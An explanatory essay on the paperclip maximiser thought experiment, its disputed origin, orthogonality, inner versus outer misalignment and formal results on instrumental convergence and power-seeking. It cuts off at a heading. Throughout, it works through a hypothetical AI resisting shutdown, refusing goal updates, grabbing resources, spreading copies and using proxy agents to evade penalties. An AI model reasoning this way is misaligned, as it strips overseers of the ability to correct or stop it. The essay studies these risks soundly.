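# The paperclip maximiser and the argument that the first misaligned superintelligence could be the only one that matters

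## What is the paperclip maximiser and where did it come from?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which destroys humanity in the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the scenario in 2003. It has since become the standard illustration, among people who worry about advanced AI, of what could go wrong if a machine far more capable than any human had a goal nobody wanted it to have.

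The original paperclip maximiser takes up only a few sentences of Bostrom's six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first remarked that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to alter it. Some pages later, he explained that such a machine might come to exist if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then start turning the whole Earth, and after that growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say what would happen to people, but the implication is clear. He also thought that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, in which case one team's design error would affect everyone.

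The example works better with a trivial goal. If the machine were trying to cure cancer or win a war, readers would start arguing about whether the result was worth the harm. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, notes that paperclips have no such emotional load and that nobody is likely to build a machine to maximise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with his own claim to the idea, gave a further reason in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He recalled answering somebody who held that humans should not stand in the way of smarter minds, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He wanted a counterexample that even a very open-minded observer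 would find worthless, and said that "no matter how long you stare at a paperclip, it still seems pretty pointless."

### The terms of the argument

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from original scientific work to practical wisdom and dealing with other people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, doesn't meet this definition because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community don't meet it either. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The machine in the story would therefore surpass people at finance, persuasion and weapons design as well as metallurgy.

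A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final one. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips. Getting steel, electricity and a knowledge of chemistry are instrumental goals, and it would drop any of them that stopped leading to more paperclips. A system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers did not intend and would not want pursued. For example, a machine ordered to make ten thousand paperclips for a stationery firm is aligned if it makes them and stops, but misaligned if it goes on to pull down the neighbouring houses for their wiring.

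"Maximiser" has a technical sense, which comes from decision theory. An agent of this kind gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks its options by expected utility: the utility of each outcome that might follow, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*,

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, specifies the utility function as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Leave durability aside and suppose the machine has two plans. One is certain to yield a million paperclips. The other has a 1% chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields none. The gamble has an expected value of ten million, so the machine gambles. The word "linear" does a lot of work here,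 because it means that the billionth paperclip is worth exactly as much as the first and no quantity is ever enough. The machine does not have to calculate perfectly. Yudkowsky requires only that, of two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

### Could anything so clever want something so silly?

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A mind that can outthink all of humanity could therefore still have the goal of making paperclips, although many people expect such a mind to notice that paperclips are not worth having. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other.

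In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by first imagining a visitor from another dimension who promises our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become extremely good at making paperclips. They would keep growing food, because workers need to eat, and they would fund research into better methods. All of this would be for the sake of making paperclips, but nobody would think the civilisation less intelligent for it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, without any payment, would face the same planning problem, so Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should solve it any worse.

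An exchange from 2004 shows how hard the intuition is to give up. Keith Henson, writing on the SL4 mailing list, suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers because they do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had given the machine a different final goal, holding papers together, and treated paperclips as a means to it. A machine whose final goal is paperclips could know everything about offices and still have no reason to change that goal. It would have a reason to keep it, because a version of itself that wanted report covers would make fewer paperclips.

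One serious objection to the thesis is moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly grasps that something is good has some motive to pursue it. If that holds for every possible mind, a superintelligence that understood ethics could not be indifferent to it. Yudkowsky rejects this view and thinks a mind could know everything about what is good and still go on making paperclips. Sam Harris, who interviewed him, suspects that intelligence and some values eventually converge, though he allows that they can stay apart for a very long time. Harris also reported the physicist David Deutsch's opinion that any AI we build will be an extension of ourselves, like our descendants, and will carry our values forward. Yudkowsky answered that definitions cannot settle what a given computer system will do when somebody switches it on. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about much of the wider case,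 agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge (Caplan, 2016).

The offer of payment makes a good case that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but it does not show how likely one is. Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence and values are unrelated in every mind. He thinks making a human smarter may well change their values, and he mildly objects to the word "orthogonality" for that reason. The thesis implies that people cannot rely on a machine to be benevolent simply because it is clever. Its goals will depend on how people build it.

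### Who thought of it first

The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have no admirable qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems extremely stupid to us only because we judge it with our full set of human moral faculties. He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

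Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003 and the text appeared on his website within days, more than four months after Yudkowsky's March message. But academics submit conference papers well before they deliver them, so Bostrom may have written his paragraph before that message. The two men knew each other's work, and the paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

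Neither man's later testimony settles who came up with the idea. Asked in 2018, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he remembered describing the idea at greater length. No one is known to have found it, but that is only weak evidence against its existence, because searches of the archives have been incomplete. One search dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, although the exchange with Henson took place there that February. The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has also changed. According to its revision history, it first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. The earliest dated mention is Yudkowsky's and the earliest worked-out scenario is Bostrom's, but the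 surviving documents do not establish whether either man took the idea from the other.

### A goal wrongly specified, or wrongly learned

Who came first matters mainly because the two men told different stories. In Bostrom's, the programmers choose a bad top goal for the machine, and the machine works as designed. Most retellings follow this version, often simplifying it so that somebody orders a computer to make paperclips and it obeys too well. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog post by Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, introduces the paperclip maximiser this way, as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence".

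Yudkowsky says that this distorts what he meant. In his account, nobody mentions paperclips to the machine. Its makers try to give it a sensible goal, the attempt fails for technical reasons, and the machine ends up with a goal that looks random from outside. A molecule-sized shape resembling a paperclip happens to satisfy that goal best. The shape is tiny because a maximiser that values a pattern can make more copies from the same matter if each copy is smaller. A gram of iron, roughly one ordinary paperclip, contains about 10²² atoms, which is enough for a billion billion objects of ten thousand atoms each. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry "Squiggle Maximizer" at some point between September 2020 and April 2023 to separate this version from the factory story. Some users reasonably objected that the squiggle maximiser is a different idea and not a better name for the old one.

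Researchers call the programmers' error outer misalignment and the failure of training inner misalignment. The LessWrong post *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* illustrates both with a man, John, and his superintelligent AI, Mary. In the outer case, John asks for as many paperclips as Mary can get, and she takes the request literally and consumes the world to supply them. John could have avoided this by asking for ten. In the inner case, John asks for ten, or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary makes mountains of paperclips anyway, because some quirk of her architecture and training data has left her wanting paperclips whatever John requests.

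The remedy for a wrongly specified goal is to specify a better one. Bostrom proposed making friendliness the top goal, and suggested that the superintelligence could help its makers work out what they really intended. He also recommended building the machine with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, because a machine with a friendly top goal would see that abandoning it would make friendly outcomes less likely, and so would keep it. These proposals assume that programmers can write a goal into the machine and have it stay there. Better wording doesn't help if the machine has learned the wrong goal. In that case, its makers need a training method that reliably produces the goal they have in mind, and a way to check that it did.

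Good behaviour is poor evidence on that last point, as Yudkowsky argued in the same year that the paperclip example first appeared. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that AIs should learn to value human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language, with human experts training them to recognise it. Yudkowsky objected in a message on 29 May 2003, which Hibbard (2003) quoted the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy such a goal, and that the system would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or judged that it would lose the fight. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent mind would develop a rich model in which happiness means family, freedom and meaningful work. He said his own model of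 the world never suggested replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard's simple values grew into love in a human brain, and the two men disagreed about whether they would do the same in a machine.

The mannequins are essentially squiggles, and they predate Bostrom's talk by two months. The example doesn't fit neatly into either story, because people choose the target and experts train the machine on it, but the disaster comes from what best satisfies the goal the machine has learned. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that "the scary part is someone getting the definitions *wrong*", which is much closer to Bostrom's worry. He seems to have feared both failures in 2003 and sharpened the distinction later. The wrongly learned goal fits present practice better, because companies train today's leading AI systems on data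 and feedback, and programmers have nowhere to type in a top goal.

### What the story claims

In both versions, the programmers mean well and the machine has no hostility towards anyone. Yudkowsky's version doesn't require stupidity either. He expects the first general AI to come from a research laboratory dedicated to building one, whose staff are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips, and he dismisses the runaway factory as a film plot that requires somebody to be a fool. Bostrom's programmers do make a mistake, but they are competent enough to build a superintelligence, and careful people could make the same mistake.

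Paperclips stand in for any of the many possible outcomes that are worthless by human standards, and nobody offers the story as a forecast. Bostrom also worried about a subtler outcome, a "false utopia" that we might now judge desirable but that turns out to have lost something essential to human flourishing. Despite the danger, his paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help deal with other threats to human survival.

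Yudkowsky has noticed that people object to different parts of the argument. Those who revere intelligence readily accept that a superintelligence would be powerful, but don't see why it would bother with paperclips. Those who think of computers as lifeless and literal can believe it would make paperclips, but find the idea that it would be powerful absurd. The orthogonality thesis responds to the first objection, but not to that of someone like the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who by Harris's account said that if an AI started making too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun.

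## Why would a machine that only wants paperclips take everything?

Tyson's plan to unplug the machine works only if the machine lets him do it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave reasons to think it would not, and they have little to do with paperclips. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, guard their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

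Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help agents across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. People feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want. He listed five convergent goals: survival, an unchanged final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

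### From paperclips to everything else

Suppose the machine makes a million paperclips a day and expects to run for another ten years, which would yield about 3.65 billion. An engineer is on the way to switch it off. Doing nothing would yield no more paperclips, while trying to lock the door, with a 1% chance of keeping her out, has an expected yield of 36.5 million. A failed attempt leaves the machine no worse off, because she was going to switch it off anyway.

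*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that shutdown sets back any goal that requires the agent to keep operating, so the machine has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. Omohundro (2016) made the same point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* about a chess robot, which can't play chess if somebody has turned it off. He reported that although adults at his lectures had stood up red-faced and screaming, his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the point to friends.

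A paperclip maximiser only needs something to keep working for paperclips, and a copy on another continent would do. Omohundro later expected, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), that systems would spread copies of themselves around for safety. He thought each copy would usually still protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The engineer now returns with an update that would make the machine value staples as well. The machine would refuse because its updated self would make fewer paperclips, which is also why it would not switch to report covers. Bostrom considers preserving goals a more fundamental motive than survival for software, which can change bodies easily. But he says an agent might adopt a new final goal so that trading partners can trust its promises, or delete part of its goal if storing it takes too much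 space for the rare cases it covers. Omohundro adds that a defeated system would accept a change that keeps some of its original goal if the alternative is destruction, so a paperclip maximiser about to be scrapped might well agree to value staples too.

Better thinking helps because the machine often has to choose without knowing enough. Say it has two alloys, and one will make a million paperclips while the other will crumble and make none. If it can't tell them apart, guessing gives it an expected 500,000. With a free test first, it gets the full million. In general, the value of learning some fact *s* before choosing an action *a* is

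$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a EU(a \mid s)\right] - \max_a EU(a) \geq 0$$

The value of information to an agent is never negative, because the agent can act as if it had learned nothing. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) connects this result, known as Good's theorem, to the claim that agents with very different goals will seek information.

The theorem applies only to free information, and thinking usually takes time and resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A machine with reliable expert advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence. But Bostrom expects an agent with a fairly unbounded goal to value intelligence very highly if it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

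Better technology would let the machine make more paperclips. A design that needs half as much wire doubles the number of paperclips it can make from the same amount of metal, and the machine has to invent it only once to benefit for as long as it runs. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would probably develop very precise manufacturing and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find.

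With those probes, the machine would not stop at the Earth. One successful launch could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so further resources would take very little effort to acquire. According to Bostrom, even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences and compute better plans for the planet. A paperclip maximiser has a more direct reason to expand, since it could turn every extra gram into another paperclip. Omohundro expects such systems to take what others own by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and gives the example of a chess robot that robs banks to pay for chess tutors.

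The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories like this project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide for a reading group on Bostrom's work, quotes his argument that natural selection gave some primates a desire to dominate and that a clever machine need not have one. He is probably right, but the argument that a paperclip maximiser would take everything doesn't assume that desire. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on their book's website, reply that matter and energy are useful for almost every goal, and that a chess program can beat an opponent without feeling competitive.

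### What people are worth in paperclips

Yudkowsky warned that an AI could destroy people without having any feelings about them, because "you are made out of atoms", which it could use for something else. However, people would provide very little of the raw material available to it.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. At one gram each, that is enough for 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips if the machine can use every element, and about a third as many if it needs iron. Eight billion people, at an average of 50 kilograms including children, have a mass of 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms. That is enough for 4 × 10¹⁴ paperclips, and is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Earth's mass. If the machine used up the planet at a steady rate over a thousand years, it would spend about two thousandths of a second on human bodies.

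People matter much more as possible opponents than as raw material. Suppose they have one chance in a million of stopping the machine before it gets started. That chance lowers its expected output by 6 × 10²¹ paperclips, fifteen million times what their bodies would yield. They could also build a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, expect a superintelligence to worry about this in particular, because a second superintelligence might force it to share the universe or even destroy it. They add that it would have to act by a deadline it doesn't control, which might push a young AI into acting too early.

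Even people who posed no threat to the machine would be in its way. They need farmland, water, energy and a livable climate, and a planet-wide paperclip industry would compete with them for land, water and energy and could easily ruin the climate. If its factories gave off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, that heat alone would warm the planet by roughly six or seven degrees Celsius. Producing it would take about six hundred times humanity's present energy use, which is very little for a machine that is dismantling the planet. In this version, people die as a side effect of construction.

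### Would a smaller order be safe?

Bostrom argues that asking for fewer paperclips might not make the machine safe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he writes that an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips might never stop working on them. In the story of John and Mary, by contrast, John was supposed to be safe if he ordered ten paperclips instead of as many as possible.

Give the machine a utility of 1 if at least a million good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It has made them, counted them and become 99.9% sure that the job is done, so stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999. Suppose that each recount would find and correct half of whatever errors remain. After *n* recounts the expected utility is

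$$EU_n = 1 - 0.001 \times 2^{-n}$$

The machine's confidence in its count is 0.9995 after one recount and about 0.999999 after ten. It never reaches 1, because a sensible agent is never completely certain of a fact about the world. If recounting has no downside by the machine's own standards, another recount is always better than stopping.

A million paperclips would weigh one tonne, but the machine could use far more resources to check that it had met its goal. It could build finer scales, then a laboratory to test the scales, and then an enormous computer to work out whether it had overlooked some obscure way of failing. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for its goal, however harmless the goal looks. Marvin Minsky's older example of an AI that takes over the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis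 has the same structure.

The argument depends heavily on checks being free. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information does no harm, and a recount that could not change what the machine does next is worth nothing. Some ways of getting resources are also dangerous. Seizing a power station might provoke people into bombing the factory, and further checking can gain the machine at most 0.001. If it thinks the chance of losing its paperclips in such an attack is much above one in a thousand, it does better to leave the power station alone. A machine with the unlimited goal would accept far worse odds because it has much more to gain. The smaller order therefore makes a weak machine cautious, but it gives little protection from one strong enough to take the power station safely.

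### Repairing the goal

With a limit of a million, the machine gains nothing from making more paperclips, but it can still use more resources to become more certain that it has made a million. One remedy is to penalise effort. If each recount subtracts 0.00001 from its utility, the machine stops after six, because the seventh would add less than that. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* similarly lists using as few resources as possible among the goals that would limit an AI's growth. Bostrom also exempts from his warning about the million paperclips an AI whose final goal penalises strategies with "excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world".

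Designers who penalise effort or impact have to define it, and an agent will look for whatever the definition leaves out. If the penalty covers the electricity the machine uses, the machine can get another one to do the counting. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected this kind of evasion from systems whose designers had given them a revulsion to modifying themselves. Such systems might build proxy agents to do the forbidden computations. Impact is even harder to define. A machine that loses points whenever the world departs from its expected course might prevent people from reacting to its paperclips.

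One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought this worry overblown. He proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world, and argued that an AI unable to understand the second half of that order could hardly be trusted to understand the first. Bostrom answers such objections by saying that the AI may understand what people meant and still pursue only what its goal specifies. That answer was more convincing when people expected to write goals in code. The commenter has a point, because a system that learns about paperclips from human language can learn what counts as disturbing the world from the same texts, but its makers still have to get it to care about what it has learned.

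The makers could have the machine settle for good enough, which economists call satisficing, instead of maximising. If it accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, then at 99.9% it would have no reason to recount anything. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. Conquering the planet first would also meet the standard, and so would building a maximiser to do the work. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)*, wrote that he didn't know what to make of this, because Bostrom seemed to think the risk remained significant however far-fetched the possibilities became. His unease seems justified. The satisficer has no reason to avoid a catastrophic plan, but the recounting machine is much worse because it has a positive reason to keep expanding. How much safer the satisficer is depends on which acceptable plan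 it finds first.

The makers could also have the machine discount the future heavily, which would weaken its reasons to invest for the long term. If it values each day's paperclips 10% less than those of the day before, a steady million a day is worth ten million of today's paperclips in total. Closing the factory for thirty days to double production afterwards is worth only about 850,000, so the machine keeps the factory open and doesn't expand. With a discount of 0.1% a day, staying open is worth 1 billion and closing to expand is worth 1.94 billion, so it expands. The heavier discount also gives the machine much less reason to resist a shutdown planned for next year.

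Bostrom pointed out that discounting alone never gives the machine a date on which to stop expanding. For a probe to be launched in a hundred million years, the discount shrinks the present value of both the gains and the resources used to almost nothing, by roughly the same factor. The factors differ somewhat because the gains come some time after the launch, and a steep enough discount over that interval would make each probe not worth launching. But even the steepest discount would not stop a machine that could gain from seizing the factory next door this afternoon. It would also make the machine useless for any long project, which gives its makers a strong reason to choose a gentler one.

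### What the derivation takes for granted

Even if resources would be useful to the machine, it might not take them at humanity's expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats catastrophic goal pursuit as a much stronger claim than goal pursuit, and finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the later theorems establish the stronger claim. Several assumptions are needed to conclude that a paperclip maximiser would cause a catastrophe because resources are useful to it.

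The machine must have a stable goal that concerns the outside world. Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Such a machine could still be harmful. Bostrom compares an AI that has seized control of its own reward signal to a junkie, and thinks it might take over all available resources to keep the signal at its maximum.

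The goal must also extend far enough into the future for long-term plans to help achieve it. Bostrom's argument that an agent will try to survive assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future". A program whose only goal is to make the next paperclip has little reason to build a power station and no reason to resist being switched off tomorrow.

The argument also assumes that nothing else matters to the machine. Omohundro's chess robot becomes a killer because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so he recommends adding social values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have many final goals, in which case nobody can conclude that it would resist shutdown unless they know how it balances them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that a truly intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. Evolution gave humans no single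 utility function, and AI systems learn from texts that express diverse human values. But having many goals gives people little protection if none of those goals concerns them, because the machine could still use the planet to pursue each one. A goal that concerns people's lives or wishes would help if it outweighed the rest.

Finally, the machine needs some chance of success. Bostrom concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources or face equally powerful competitors. But if the machine values every extra paperclip equally, even a tiny chance can be enough. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of converting the whole Earth is worth six trillion expected paperclips, so the machine would prefer it to a certain trillion, unless waiting or cooperating offered something better. A weak paperclip maximiser might therefore want to try as much as a powerful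 one, and people would be safe from it only because it would almost certainly fail.

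## Do most goals lead to seeking power?

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case, because no number of paperclips is enough for it. Bostrom's thesis covers agents with a wide range of final goals, and several researchers have tried to prove a version of it.

A toy case contains most of the idea. An agent has to pick one of two doors. One leads to a single fixed outcome, and the other leads to a room where the agent can choose freely among *n* different outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so give each of the *n* + 1 outcomes a utility drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and the agent prefers the fixed outcome only if that one happens to be it. Therefore

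$$P(\text{agent prefers the free choice}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The chance is 50% with one outcome in the room, 90% with nine and 99.9% with 999. Now suppose the fixed outcome is shutdown and the others are things the agent could bring about if it kept running. Almost all such agents would avoid shutdown, even though the calculation doesn't assume that they want to survive.

The calculation assumes that the agent's utilities are random and that there is a sensible way of counting outcomes. Most later disagreement is about one of these two assumptions.

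### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from numerical rewards. Their setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the highest possible total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fraction γ.

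In their running example, the agent starts at a junction, where it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. It can never return to the junction. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after each visit.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

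$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if its reward function were *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If the rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The corresponding state on the left has a power of about 7/12 for a patient agent, because an agent that prefers the awkward state can occupy it only every other step.

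These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. To avoid that, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can end up either in shutdown or in one of the two states on the right. The rewards are 5, 2 and 0. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible arrangements, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. "Most reward functions" means that, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour one option as favour the other. This definition only counts the shuffled versions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some of them than others.

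Under certain conditions, one option is optimal for more reward functions than another if what the agent could do after taking it includes a relabelled copy of everything it could do after taking the other. This result holds at every discount rate, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply. A second theorem covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of possible final states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, running into the ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while other directions keep thousands of endings available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the score.

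This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent access to three endings (power 3/4), while going north-east gives it access to only two of them (power 2/3). North-east is still optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because an agent whose favourite ending is one of those two gains nothing from access to the third, and going north would be a detour.

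The paper's results are limited because real agents rarely see the whole state of the world and learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they did not yet understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

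Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement that agents choose optimally. They found that what matters is whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that rearranging its goal can change its choice. Suppose each goal that leads a procedure to choose shutdown can be rearranged into nine goals that lead it to choose something else, and none of these sets of nine overlap. Then at least nine times as many goals lead the procedure to avoid shutdown as to choose it, however clumsily it works. The result covers many kinds of agent, including some that learn as they go, but it is still a count of rearranged goals.

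### Power as a menu of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree, without using rewards or Markov processes. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and each path ends in a final outcome. Any plan the agent follows gives each outcome some probability, and that list of probabilities is a lottery. An agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, so a more powerful position offers a wider range of them.

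He then imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random. The distribution can be anything that doesn't favour any outcome in advance or exclude any kind of preference, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A feature of the agent's position, such as power, is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose an option with more of it as an option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every permitted distribution.

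According to Proposition 1, power is strictly convergent when the larger menu contains everything on the smaller one and something else. Suppose one branch offers an agent paperclips, staples or any gamble between them, and another offers all of this plus drawing pins. A third of random agents like drawing pins best and take the larger menu. The rest don't mind which menu they get and toss a coin, so two thirds of all agents take the larger menu.

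The proof works the same way. No agent can do worse with the larger menu, so the proof only has to show that some do better. The lotteries on the smaller menu form a solid shape without dents, because the agent can always mix two of them by tossing a coin. If the larger menu adds a lottery outside that shape, a flat surface can separate the two, and that surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything inside. Slightly different utility functions also rank it first, and together they have some positive probability, so the larger menu is better on average.

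In Proposition 2, the larger menu extends the smaller one in every direction, which makes power absolutely convergent. Suppose the smaller menu offers only an equal chance of paperclips, staples and drawing pins, and the larger one lets the agent move up to ten percentage points of probability from any of these to any other. Every agent with a preference can then move some probability from the item it likes least to its favourite. The general proof works the same way, starting from the agent's best lottery on the smaller menu. More money or computing power might help an agent in roughly this way, whatever it wanted. Tarsney adds that any agent with a preference would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger menu.

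Survival fits this framework quite well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither proposition applies to them exactly.

Tarsney therefore also compares menus after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, and the results are weaker. Suppose one branch gives paperclips a probability of 1/2, staples 1/3 and drawing pins 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries. Both give drawing pins 1/6, but one gives paperclips 1/3 and staples 1/2, and the other gives paperclips 1/6 and staples 2/3. After swapping paperclips with staples, the first branch's lottery is one of the two in the second branch. Yet an agent that prefers paperclips to staples takes the first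 branch and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. The extra lottery attracts only agents that would have taken the second branch anyway. Strict convergence returns if the relabelled menu lies wholly inside the larger one, without touching its edges.

### Vetoes and boosts

Tarsney's Proposition 5 rules out any measure of power that scores every position so that a random agent would usually choose the higher score.

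Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

An easily pleased agent gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. The veto lets it eliminate the bad outcome and be certain of satisfaction, while the boost still leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so it wants to make that one as likely as possible.

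| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased by all but one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Pleased by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the veto, while the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost. A ranking that puts the veto higher is therefore wrong about a population of hard-to-please agents, one that puts the boost higher is wrong about easily pleased agents, and one that puts them equal is wrong about both. This holds even if nobody knows which outcomes the agents like. So no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an unknown agent will choose.

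Knowing more about how utilities arise doesn't necessarily help. Suppose they are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent then takes the veto if the sum of its two middle utilities is greater than the sum of its highest and lowest, and takes the boost if it is smaller. Each happens exactly half the time. An AI system choosing between the ability to block what it hates and the ability to promote what it loves faces the same choice, and instrumental convergence doesn't predict which it will take.

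### From useful to catastrophic

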